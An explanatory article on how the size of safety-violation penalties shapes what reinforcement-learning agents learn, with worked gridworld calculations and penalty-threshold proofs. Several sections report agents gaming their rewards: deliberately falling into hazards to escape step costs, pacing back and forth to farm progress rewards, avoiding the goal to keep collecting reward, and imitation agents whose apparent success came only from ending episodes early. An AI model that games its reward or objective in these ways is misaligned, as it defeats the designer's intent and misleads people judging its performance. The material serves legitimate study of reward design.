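# Penalties for safety violations in reinforcement learning: how their size shapes what an agent learns

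## How rewards, step costs and penalties combine

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a game character, improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and training aims to make the sum of these rewards as large as possible. Designers who want the agent to avoid some harm often add a penalty, which is a negative reward for crashing, falling or breaking a rule. The penalty counts towards the same sum, so its effect depends on the other rewards.

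### A robot, a door and a pit

Suppose a robot on a floor of square tiles has to leave by a door, and a pit lies on the direct path to it. The *state* is the information about the current situation that the agent uses to choose an action, here the tile under the robot. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring tile or a turn spent standing still. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state.

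The *reward function* gives the robot a number after each step. This one has three parts: a *goal reward* of 10 for going through the door, a *step cost* of 1 for every step, which encourages speed, and a *violation penalty* for falling into the pit. Step costs and penalties are written as positive numbers and subtracted. The 10 and the 1 come from a grid world in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a robot looks for its charging station and loses 5 points if it hits a wall. The door and the pit are both *terminal states*, so the episode (one attempt at the task) ends there and no further reward, positive or negative, follows.

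The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many tasks add a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Because the floor is slippery, the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. Its *expected return* is the average over many episodes, and the *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected return.

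The robot can reach the door by two routes. The short route takes four moves along the edge of the pit, with a one-in-ten chance of falling in on the second move. The detour takes eight moves and carries no risk. Without discounting, the detour always returns 10 − 8 = 2. The short route returns 6 when it succeeds, and when it fails the robot loses two step costs and the penalty P, so the average return is 5.2 − 0.1P. With a penalty of 5, the average is 4.7, and the optimal policy takes the short route. With a penalty of 50, the average is 0.2, and the detour is better. The optimal policy switches to the detour once the penalty exceeds 32.

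In general form, the detour is optimal when

q × (P + g) > c × m

where q is the chance of a fall, g the goal reward, c the step cost and m the number of extra moves that the detour takes on average (4.2 in this example, since a fall cuts some attempts short). The left side holds a small surprise. A fall costs the robot the penalty and also the goal reward it would have collected, so a bigger goal reward makes this robot more careful: with 40 points for the door, any penalty above 2 is enough. That is only so because the safe route leads to the same door. Where safety means giving up the goal, a bigger goal reward pulls towards the hazard. Solved for q, the inequality yields the break-even risk, the chance of a fall at which the two routes tie.

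Discounting with γ = 0.9 raises the changeover from 32 to about 46.5, mainly because the goal reward arrives later on the detour and is discounted more.

### Only relative sizes matter to the optimum

A penalty of 50 is neither large nor small until one knows the other rewards.

| Goal reward | Step cost | Penalty | Short route returns | Detour returns | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 4.7 | 2 | short |
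| 10 | 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 2 | detour |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 20 | short |
| 100 | 10 | 500 | 2 | 20 | detour |

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every expected return by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This is also why published penalties look so different. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), on simulated pedestrians, puts the best collision penalty at about 0.05. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) uses 2,000 for a ship, but we can't tell from these two figures which designer cared more about collisions.

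Adding the same number to every reward is harmless in a task with no terminal states, but it changes the optimal policy when there are true terminal states, as *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) points out. If we add 2 to each step's reward in the robot's world, every turn earns 1 point, so the robot can collect reward forever by never going through the door. A step cost lowers every reward by the same amount. This penalizes the agent for staying in the episode, whatever it does there, and makes every terminal state more attractive, including the pit.

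### The optimal policy and the learned policy

Everything so far concerns the best policy under a given reward function. A learning algorithm may not find that policy, and much of the disagreement about penalties comes from confusing the best policy with the one the algorithm finds.

If the designer knows every probability in the environment, a planning method such as value iteration can compute the optimal policy by repeatedly updating each state's value from the rewards and values of the states that can follow. A learning agent usually doesn't know these probabilities. It has to try actions, including some that land it in the pit, and estimate from the results what each action is worth. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the list of estimates with a neural network, and Skalse and colleagues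 note that the algorithm is then not guaranteed to reach the optimal policy.

The gap between theory and practice is clearest with reward scale, which in theory should make no difference. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) multiplied all rewards in a tiny problem by a constant, and the performance of A2C, a common algorithm, fell rapidly once the constant was much above or below 1. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), by contrast, a well-chosen constant more than doubled the average reward of PPO, another widely used algorithm, on three simulated walking and hopping tasks. The paper hypothesizes that the constant brings the rewards into line with the network's initial estimates of value. If so, a penalty of 1,000 next to step costs of 1 is hard for a network to learn from, apart from its effect on the optimal policy.

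A step cost adds a constant offset to the rewards. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), such an offset forces the learner to estimate how long the episode will last, and if the offset is large, estimating this can dominate the rest of what it has to learn.

Some algorithms deliberately favour partly random policies because randomness helps exploration, and Skalse and colleagues show that the scale of the rewards does matter for such policies. If the robot with a penalty of 50 chooses between the first moves of the two routes with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their expected returns, it sets out along the edge in 14% of episodes. Dividing every reward by ten raises this to 46%, and multiplying every reward by ten lowers it to almost zero, although the optimal policy is the detour in all three cases.

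Studies of penalties provide different kinds of evidence. Exact calculation shows which policy is optimal in one fully known environment, and a proof shows this for a whole class of environments, given its assumptions. Training runs show what one algorithm learned on one task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) audits published reward functions independently of any algorithm. Such an audit can reveal that a reward function ranks a reckless drive above a careful one, but it cannot predict how a trained car will behave. Studies of designers show where the reward and penalty values came from. Language-model training tests whether the same trade-offs appear outside robotics and gridworlds.

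### Three ways a penalty goes wrong

If the penalty is too small, the agent may accept the hazard. With a penalty below 32, the robot does better by taking the shortcut and occasionally falling. An agent may even head for the hazard on purpose. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain of four states with a step cost of 1, where the goal is two moves away and an unsafe terminal state is one move away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the optimal policy goes straight there, because that ends the episode a step sooner. Any penalty above 2 prevents this when the moves are reliable. If the agent may get stuck on the way to the goal, the penalty has to be larger, or the agent will still lose less reward by entering the unsafe state.

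The incentive to end an episode early may explain some results that look like failures to learn. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move among pillars at a constant cost per step. In preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode, one policy collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The paper treats this as a failure to learn and made collisions non-terminal, but a policy that learned to collide early to escape the step cost would produce the same result.

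The agent may instead learn to do nothing. Suppose the detour is closed and there is no step cost. The short route now returns 9 − 0.1P on average and standing still returns 0, so the optimal policy is to stand still whenever the penalty P exceeds 90. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* describes a ship controller whose designers anticipated this problem. Under their first reward function, a vessel that stood still in a safe place earned zero, so they added a constant step cost throughout the voyage. But a step cost can also make a hazard that ends the episode attractive, so a designer who raises either the step cost or the penalty often has to reconsider the other.

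A robot can also learn to do nothing at penalties where the optimal policy would still go for the door. Suppose a robot early in training makes half its moves at random and falls in on half its attempts. With a penalty of 50, the short route is worth 4 points to a robot that has mastered it but −20 to this beginner. If the beginner learns from these losses to avoid the edge, it never gets the practice that would make the route worthwhile.

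A large penalty can also make learning take too long. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent in a grid with a lava tile, a goal reward of 1 and a step cost of 0.1, and varied the lava penalty between 0 and 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed convergence. *OptLayer* (2017) reports similar problems in a simulated task with obstacles. With a collision penalty of 20, the agent never learned to avoid collisions, and with 1,000 it collided less but also explored less. The range of penalties that work can be fairly wide. In another grid world, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) obtained good results with penalty weights of 1, 5 and 10, while a weight of 0.001 was close to having no penalty.

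### Reward shaping

A penalty for falling into the pit applies to an outcome the designer cares about, while a penalty for walking on a tile next to the pit is meant to help the agent avoid that outcome. Adding rewards or penalties of the second kind to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues warn that it can make learning faster while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and that the designer may notice only the faster learning. A penalty for walking near the pit can help the agent avoid falling, but it can also discourage the agent from escaping a fire if the only way out runs along the edge.

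One form of shaping provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), with zero for terminal states, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at each step. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel over an episode, leaving −Φ(starting state) for every route that ends at the door or in the pit. The robot can therefore receive a bonus for each tile it moves towards the door without gaining anything by pacing back and forth, because each step back cancels the bonus for the step forward. An ordinary violation penalty doesn't have this property, and shouldn't, because it is meant to change which policy is optimal.

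### The constrained problem

A designer can limit the hazard instead of penalising it. In the *constrained problem*, the agent maximises reward while keeping a separately measured safety cost within a stated limit. For example, the robot might have to reach the door at the lowest total step cost while falling in no more than 5% of episodes.

The best policy within the budget takes each route half the time, but no penalty makes it the only optimal policy. Below 32 the optimal policy always takes the edge and falls 10% of the time, above 32 it never falls, and at exactly 32 the two routes are equally good. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show the same jump from too much violation to needless caution in a one-variable example, minimising cos(x) while sin(x) stays under a limit. No penalty weight makes the best permitted solution optimal there. They argue more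 broadly that a weight sets an exchange rate between safety and performance, and that the resulting level of safety is found only by training. In one of their examples, a network that had to lose half its parameters, finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs. Constrained methods commonly search for the weight within a single run by using a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the cost is over budget and falls when it is under.

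Nangue Tasse and colleagues take the opposite side. They object that a constrained method needs a budget and a cost function, which can be as hard to design as the reward function. They prefer to keep one reward and calculate a large enough penalty for it. The two positions partly address different needs. Ramirez and colleagues are concerned with requirements whose level someone has set in advance, and they accept penalties for softer preferences. Nangue Tasse and colleagues want the probability of harm to be as low as the environment allows, so they have no budget to specify.

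## Exact solutions in small worlds

Anyone who knows all the probabilities in an environment can calculate the penalty at which its optimal policy changes, without training an agent. Only toy environments are simple enough to work through by hand, but the same arithmetic explains behaviour that looks like a software bug in larger ones, such as an agent deliberately running into danger or loitering beside its goal.

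### Break-even risk

Suppose an agent can choose between a risky option and a safe one. The risky option returns S if it succeeds and F if it ends in a violation, which happens with probability q. The safe option returns A. On average the risky option returns (1 − q)S + qF, and setting this equal to A gives the break-even risk:

q = (S − A) / (S − F)

At any risk below the break-even level, the optimal policy takes the risky option. The numerator is what the agent gains over the safe option when the risky option succeeds, and the denominator is the drop from success to violation. A bigger penalty lowers F and so lowers the break-even risk, but no finite penalty brings that risk to zero.

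Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that scores 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers put the three outcomes in the right order, but a drive with a 10% chance of crashing still returns 4 on average, and few owners would agree that it is better than staying parked. The break-even risk is 10/60, or about 17%. To rule out a 10% risk, the crash penalty would have to be more than 90, and to rule out a risk of one in 10,000 it would have to be almost 100,000. Knox recommends checking published reward functions with this calculation and restating the result as kilometres per collision.

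### A short path and a safe one

The safe option need not be staying at home. Take an agent that earns 10 for reaching a goal and pays c for every step. A short path takes four steps and carries a 5% chance of death at its end, with a penalty of P. A long path takes ten steps and is safe. The expected returns are

short path: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05P − 4c = 9.5 − 0.05P − 4c

long path: 10 − 10c

The long path is better when P > 120c − 10. The penalty must therefore exceed 2 at a step cost of 0.1 and 50 at a step cost of 0.5. This is a 25-fold increase for a fivefold rise in step cost, because an agent that dies also loses the goal reward of 10, and that loss is most of the deterrent when the step cost is low. Below a step cost of about 0.083, the long path is better even without a penalty.

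If the long path is closed and the agent can decline the task for a return of 0, the short path is worth taking as long as 9.5 − 0.05P − 4c is positive. The agent therefore declines once P > 190 − 80c.

| Step cost | Long path beats short path when P exceeds | Declining beats short path when P exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no penalty needed | 186 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |

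A designer who would accept a 5% risk only when there is no other way to the goal needs a penalty between the two thresholds. That range is wide at a step cost of 0.1. It shrinks from both ends as the step cost rises, and disappears at a step cost of 1 because the long path then has a return of zero. A designer who would never accept a 5% risk needs a penalty above the second threshold, but the agent will then do nothing wherever the only route is this risky.

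In the example, with a step cost of 0.1 and a penalty of 50, the break-even risk is 1% when the alternative is the long path and 16% when the alternative is to decline. So how much risk an agent will take depends on its alternatives as well as the penalty. A penalty that a designer has checked on a map full of detours may permit far more risk on a map without them.

### The 4-by-3 grid

The best-known worked example is in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The numbers here are from the third edition. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four columns and three rows, and a wall fills the second square of the middle row. The top right square is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square directly below it is an exit with a reward of −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time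 and slips to each side 10% of the time. A robot that hits a wall stays where it is. Every other square has the same reward, normally −0.04, which acts as a penalty for each step. Future rewards are not discounted.

The textbook keeps the two exits fixed and varies the reward per step.

| Reward per step | What the optimal policy does |
|---|---|
| above 0 | avoids both exits for ever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | heads for +1 and takes no risk of falling into −1 |
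| −0.04 | takes the long way round, with some risk left |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | takes the shortest route to +1 and accepts the risk |
| −1.6284 or below | heads for the nearest exit, even if it is −1 |

Five more policies are optimal at step rewards that the table leaves out. Two of the printed cut-offs are slightly wrong. Solving the grid's equations again gives about −0.453 instead of −0.4278 and about −1.650 instead of −1.6284, but these corrections don't change the pattern.

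Gao (2021) points out in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that the policy for a step reward of −0.04 is cautious but not safe. The robot prefers to go round the far side of the wall. But it moves up if it ends up in the square left of the bad exit, and left if it ends up in the corner below it, and either move has a 10% chance of slipping into the −1 exit. Once the step cost is below 0.0221, the robot stops making these moves and instead keeps pushing against a wall until a slip carries it somewhere safer.

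Repeating the two-path calculation for the corner alone gives the figure of 0.0221, with pushing against the wall below in place of the detour. Moving left gets the robot out of the corner in 1.1 turns on average, but one time in nine it ends in the bad exit. Pushing against the wall is safe but takes ten turns on average. The bad exit lowers the robot's expected return by 1.77, which is the penalty of 1 plus the 0.77 it could otherwise expect to collect from the neighbouring square onwards. One ninth of 1.77 is 0.197, and 8.9 extra turns at 0.0221 each lower the return by the same amount.

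*Making Complex Decisions* includes an exercise on finding all the cut-offs, with a hint about why they are sharp. The expected return of any fixed policy is a linear function of the step reward, with a slope equal to the average number of steps the policy takes. The optimal policy at each step reward is the one with the highest line, so it changes abruptly where two lines cross.

Each extra point of penalty lowers a policy's expected return by its average number of violations. If a reckless policy and a careful one have the same expected return at some penalty, raising the penalty lowers the reckless one's return more, so the careful one is better at every higher penalty. Raising only the penalty can therefore never make the optimal policy violate more often. If a trained agent violates more often after such a change, the cause is the learning process.

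A deadline can have much the same effect as a high step cost. With three turns left, a robot in the third square of the bottom row can reach +1 only by going straight up, past the bad exit. *Making Complex Decisions* gives this as the optimal move. With 100 turns left, the robot has time to take the longer route.

### Ending an episode as a hidden penalty

In both examples, death lowered the agent's return by more than the stated penalty, because the agent also lost the reward it would have earned afterwards. It loses this future reward even when the designer sets no penalty.

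*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run, and a variant that knows its environment perfectly. Death means receiving no further observations or rewards. The paper proves that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state where the reward is always 0, although nobody has written that 0 into the reward function. If all the other rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it.

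Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that it is hard to design a safe way for it to destroy itself.

How much an agent loses by ending an episode depends on the discount factor. Suppose every step pays a constant reward r, which may be negative, and every terminal state is worth V. An agent that carries on for ever collects r/(1 − γ). One that stops after n steps collects

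r/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × (V − r/(1 − γ))

If V is larger than r/(1 − γ), the agent does best to make n as small as possible by leaving at once, and if V is smaller, it does best never to leave. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for deterministic environments.

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 point per step gives up 100 points by dying, so adding a penalty of 10 makes death only a tenth worse. An agent that loses 0.1 points per step, with no goal in reach, avoids losing 10 points by dying, and a penalty of less than 10 won't stop it from choosing to die.

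Yin and colleagues recommend tuning the terminal value, setting it lower when the step rewards are positive and higher when they are negative. This is reasonable when all terminal states are successes or all are failures. But their analysis gives every terminal state the same value, so raising it to draw the robot towards a door also makes the pit more attractive. A task with both kinds of ending needs a separate value for each.

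### When death is the cheaper way out

A step cost turns this hidden penalty into a hidden reward once the agent has more costs than gains ahead of it. Say the goal is d steps away and a pit is e steps away, and all moves are reliable. Going to the goal returns g − cd, where g is the goal reward, and jumping into the pit returns −P − ce. The agent does better to jump when

c × (d − e) > g + P

Suppose the goal reward is 10, each step costs 0.5 and there is a pit next to the agent. If the goal is ten steps away, reaching it returns 5, and the agent has no reason to jump into the pit. If the goal is 100 steps away, reaching it returns −40, and the agent jumps unless the penalty is above 39.5. The reward function is the same in both cases, and only the size of the map differs. A designer who tunes a penalty on a small test level and then moves the agent to a larger one can therefore get an agent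 that jumps into the first pit it can reach.

The same phenomenon occurs in the bottom range of the 4-by-3 grid and in the four-state chain of Nangue Tasse and colleagues. In the grid, the good exit is never far off, so the step cost has to exceed the penalty before the robot heads for the bad exit from every nearby square. In long tasks, much smaller step costs have the same effect. Without discounting, any step cost eventually adds up to more than any finite penalty, so an agent that cannot reach its goal always gets a higher return by dying.

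Raising the penalty, lowering the step cost, or letting the episode continue after a violation can each stop the agent from committing violations to avoid further step costs. The third works because a violation no longer ends the episode. But in tasks where the agent expects positive future reward, ending the episode acts as a hidden penalty, because the agent loses that reward. If the episode continues, only the explicit penalty deters violations.

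### Rewards for staying alive

Designers of walking or balancing agents often give a small reward for every step before a fall. This is sensible when staying up is the whole task. If the agent is supposed to reach a goal, the per-step reward competes with the goal reward, because reaching the goal also ends the episode.

In a variant of the two-path example, the agent receives a reward of 0.2 per step instead of a negative step reward, and it can wait at the start indefinitely. The discount factor then determines whether the agent does its job. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth 20 and the goal is worth 10, so the agent never sets off. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth only 2, so the agent goes to the goal as quickly as it safely can. Without discounting, any positive step reward collected forever outweighs any goal reward, which is why the robot in the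 4-by-3 grid avoids both exits whenever the step reward is above zero.

A single nonterminal square with a positive reward can keep an agent from finishing. Another exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* uses a 3-by-3 grid with a terminal square worth 10 in one corner and, in one version, an ordinary square worth 3 in another. Each remaining square gives a reward of -1, and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot that stays in the 3-point square and returns whenever it slips out collects roughly 250 points over time, so the optimal policy avoids the terminal square.

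Rewards for progress can have the same effect. Knox describes a grid in which the agent gets 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The return is the number of moves towards the goal, so the agent can keep increasing it by stepping away and coming back, and has no reason to reach the goal.

These effects also appear in training. Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert, using rewards from a second network that tries to tell their behaviour apart. Depending on the formula, these rewards are always positive or always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that agents with always-positive rewards failed to complete tasks that have an end point. In the simpler environments, agents with always-negative rewards completed the task even when the second network's output was a constant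 that carried no information about the expert. These agents had learned only to end the episode early, so the success rate alone would have made the imitation method look effective.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant b to every reward changes the return of an episode of T steps by bT. A negative b therefore favours short episodes, and a positive b favours long ones, as it did for the robot that could earn points for ever by staying away from the door. Knox's exact condition for the shift to be harmless is that, from each state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Tasks that end on success or failure normally don't meet this condition.

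In the two-path example, adding b to every reward lowers the step cost by b. With a penalty of 20 and a step cost of 0.1, the optimal policy is the long, safe path. Subtracting 0.4 from every reward, perhaps to keep the numbers in a convenient range for a neural network, raises the effective step cost to 0.5 and the threshold from 2 to 50. The optimal policy then switches to the short path, with its 5% chance of death, even though the penalty and goal reward in the designer's original table haven't changed.

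Adding a constant b to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the discounted sum of rewards never ends. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) states this result and uses such shifts to make agents explore more or less. The result also holds in a task with terminal states if the agent keeps receiving the constant after reaching one, which amounts to adding b/(1 − γ) to the value of every terminal state. Common training code instead sets the value after a terminal state to zero, as in the analysis of AIXI, and then the shift changes what the agent should do.

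Hahsler, in *MDP*, solves the 4-by-3 grid with code that applies no step cost to the move into an exit. This raises the value of the start square from 0.705 to 0.745, and every other ordinary square also gains 0.04. The optimal policy stays the same, because every episode that ends gains the 0.04 exactly once, on its last move, however long it has lasted.

### Unknown risks and imperfect learners

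All these results require knowing the chance of an accident, and the penalty thresholds are sensitive to it. In the two-path example with a step cost of 0.5, the long path is better once the penalty exceeds 50 if the risk is 5%. That threshold rises to 110 if the risk is 2.5%, and to 290 if it is 1%. Deterring the agent from a rarer accident takes a larger penalty, and designers know the probabilities of rare accidents least well.

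An agent that has to estimate the risk itself faces a further difficulty. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI, which has to learn what its environment is like, grows more confident that it is safe with every danger it survives. Only its own death could be evidence against this, and it can't learn after dying. Ordinary training largely avoids this problem because the agent can learn from a death and start a new episode. But an agent that takes the short path 20 times still has a 36% chance of never dying, and until it dies it has no reason to prefer the detour.

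Exact solutions also rank paths by average return, however small the difference. With a step cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 60, the long path returns 5 and the short path returns 4.5 on average. A single trip on the short path returns either 8 or −62, so a learner would need about 3,700 trips to distinguish a gap of half a point from luck with reasonable confidence. Near a threshold, trained agents may therefore end up on either path, and which one cannot be predicted from the calculation.

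Mistakes made early in learning lower the penalty at which giving up looks best, as they did for the robot at the pit. With a step cost of 0.1, if random moves raise the risk on the short path from 5% to 15%, giving up becomes the better choice at a penalty of 54 instead of 182. In cliff walking, a standard grid task, the result depends on the difference between the risk an agent faces while exploring and the risk it would face after it stopped.

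## Proofs that a finite penalty is large enough

Each calculation so far needed a complete description of one small environment. A proof can cover every environment that meets certain conditions, and several papers use one to derive a *penalty threshold*, the size above which every optimal policy avoids violations wherever it can. The proofs all use much the same argument. They compare the most an agent could gain by acting unsafely with the least it could receive by staying safe, then find a penalty that outweighs the difference. The papers make different assumptions about chance, discounting and how long a failure takes, and their thresholds range from near zero to hundreds of thousands.

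### The point of no return

A safety rule usually lists the states that count as failures, such as a car touching a pedestrian, but the decisive mistake often comes earlier. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop, even if it brakes at once. This is a doomed state, meaning that failure hasn't happened yet but no action can prevent it. The states from which an agent can avoid failure forever form the *viability kernel*, a term from control theory, and the agent is safe as long as it stays among them.

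Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that a finite penalty can keep an optimal agent inside the viability kernel. They assume that moves are deterministic, so each action in a given state always has the same result, and that failure ends the episode. They also assume that an agent outside the kernel fails within a fixed number of steps, T, whatever it does.

The proof first looks at the doomed states. The agent can at best collect the highest available reward R, say a positive one, on each of T + 1 steps. It must also pay the penalty P, and discounting can shrink that payment by a factor of γᵀ at most. Its return is therefore no higher than

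R × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − P × γᵀ

and a designer can push this as low as desired by raising P. In a viable state, by contrast, the agent can always pick a policy that never fails, and the return of that policy doesn't depend on P at all. So at some finite penalty even the best doomed state becomes worth less than the worst viable one. Allowing for the reward on the step that crosses from one to the other, Massiani and colleagues arrive at

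P* = [R × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

Here R_out is the highest reward on any step into a doomed or failed state, R_in is the lowest reward on any step that keeps the agent viable, and V_min is the return of the best safe policy from the worst viable state.

Penalties above P* all produce the same optimal behaviour. The optimal policies never fail, so raising the penalty from just above P* to a million lowers only the returns of policies that were already suboptimal. For any penalty above P*, the penalised problem has the same solutions as maximising reward with failure forbidden.

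The paper's satellite simulation shows how large the penalty may need to be. The satellite has a weak thruster and fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the only reward is 1 point for sitting at the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough, because a doomed satellite has nothing to gain. If the reward is instead 1 point for being near the right distance at any speed, the satellite can collect reward while flying too fast to save itself, and the penalty has to reach 111. A third reward function subtracts 1 point for moving fast and a small amount for using the thruster. Saving the satellite can then lose more points than letting it fail, and the required penalty is 136. The last two penalties are much larger than the rewards, but at a discount factor of 0.6, a penalty nine steps away counts for only about 1% of its size.

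The time limit T excludes many ordinary models of physical systems. A pencil released closer to upright takes longer to fall, and in a perfectly smooth model no limit covers every starting angle. Massiani and colleagues reply that real systems fail within a bounded time, whatever the smooth model predicts. For the satellite, they divide space into a finite grid, which guarantees a limit. But a finer grid may contain slower failures and would then need a larger penalty.

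### Discounting and slow failures

Thomas and colleagues obtain a simpler formula from the same idea. Their agent doesn't leave the environment when it fails. It stays in the failed state and pays a charge K at every later step. Suppose that every doomed state leads to a violation within H steps, that moves are deterministic and that rewards lie between r_min and r_max. The optimal policy then never enters a doomed state, according to the paper, if

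K > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

An agent that makes a fatal move receives at most r_max per step for H steps and then −K per step forever, a discounted total of at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Kγᴴ]/(1 − γ). An agent that stays safe receives at least r_min per step forever, a discounted total of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The second bound is larger than the first exactly when the formula holds.

With rewards between 0 and 1, it gives the following thresholds. Each total is K/(1 − γ), the discounted value, at the moment of failure, of a penalty K repeated at every step forever. These totals are comparable to a one-off penalty.

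| Steps to failure H | K at γ = 0.99 | Total at γ = 0.99 | K at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 65.3 | 193 | 1,930 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 | 37,600 | 376,000 |

If a designer used the formula's 0.65 as a one-off crash penalty, the penalty would be too small by a factor of 100.

The thresholds grow exponentially with H because the penalty is still H steps away when the agent makes the fatal move, so it counts for only γᴴ of its size. For 50 steps, that is 61% at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.5% at 0.9. To deter the agent, the designer has to multiply the penalty by 1/γᴴ. Each extra step of delay raises this factor by 1% at 0.99 and 11% at 0.9. The reward that the agent can collect between the fatal move and the violation matters much less. At γ = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 points, however large H is.

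The proof makes a small error by counting H steps of reward from the fatal move. The time limit starts at the doomed state that the move leads to, so the agent can collect one more reward, and H should be H + 1. For 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.9, this correction raises K from 193 to about 215 and the total to 2,146. The corrected result agrees with the formula for P*, which gives 2,147 for the same task.

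A more far-sighted agent doesn't always need a smaller penalty, as a second example in *Safe Value Functions* shows. A robot drives along a shelf and loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without losing more. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second while falling and then breaks. The drive from the near edge to the far end takes five seconds, and the fall takes one. For a very short-sighted robot, which discounts rewards by a factor of e every quarter of a second, the threshold is 27. It drops to about 4.2 when the same discount takes a second and a half, then climbs again, towards 6 for a robot that doesn't discount at all. Without discounting, the penalty for the crash counts in full, but so do the 5 points the robot avoids losing by falling and the 1 point it gains in the air, which add up to 6.

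Applying the penalty earlier removes the exponential factor. When one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first. For the car, this would mean a penalty at the moment when braking can no longer help, well before the impact. That moment is hard to identify. A penalty that starts too early also applies to states from which the car could still stop, and this can change which safe policy is best.

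An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment must also account for the model's errors. Thomas and colleagues extend their proof to a model that predicts a set of possible next states, provided the set always includes the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If some action is still worth at least r_min/(1 − γ) on this pessimistic estimate, the action the agent prefers is safe. In unfamiliar states, the sets may have to be so wide that no action passes this test. The algorithm they implemented averages over the predictions instead of taking the worst, because this performed better in experiments, but the guarantee doesn't cover this version.

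### Random moves and the Minmax penalty

Neither formula allows for a slippery floor. *ROSARL* (2023), whose four-state chain appeared earlier, deals with random moves and asks for a penalty that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe terminal state as low as the environment permits. The paper's name for the threshold is the *Minmax penalty*, and it is a reward, so it has a minus sign:

(R_MIN − R_MAX) × D / C

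R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest task rewards. D, the *diameter*, is the largest average number of steps before an episode ends, among policies that are certain to end it. C, the *controllability*, is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending safely.

In the chain, the hazard is one move away and the goal is two. When moves are reliable, the longest route takes two steps, so D is 2. The agent's choice fully determines the outcome, so C is 1. Rewards range from −1 for each step to 0 after the episode ends. These values give a Minmax penalty of −2, which agrees with the threshold of 2 given earlier.

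Suppose next that the agent gets stuck on the middle square nine times out of ten. Leaving that square now takes ten attempts on average, so D rises to 11 and the Minmax penalty becomes −11. Direct calculation again gives the same threshold.

The two calculations give different results if the first move instead goes in the wrong direction 40% of the time. The agent then ends safely 60% of the time if it aims for the goal and 40% of the time if it aims for the hazard, so C is 0.2. The longest average episode lasts 1.6 steps, and the Minmax penalty is −8. But the agent still loses 2 points in total if it ends at the goal and P if it ends at the hazard, so aiming for the goal is better at any penalty above 2.

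The proof explains the extra margin. Suppose an optimal policy is riskier than some other policy. By the definition of C, the other policy's risk is lower by at least C, so switching to it saves at least C × P in expected penalties. Switching may also lose task reward, but at most (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D, the gap between the best and worst reward on every step of the longest episode. If P is larger than (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D / C, switching raises the return, so the riskier policy can't have been optimal. The range of rewards must include zero, because otherwise the total reward of a short episode falls outside the limits used in the proof. The proof doesn't discount the final penalty, so the required penalty doesn't grow exponentially with delay.

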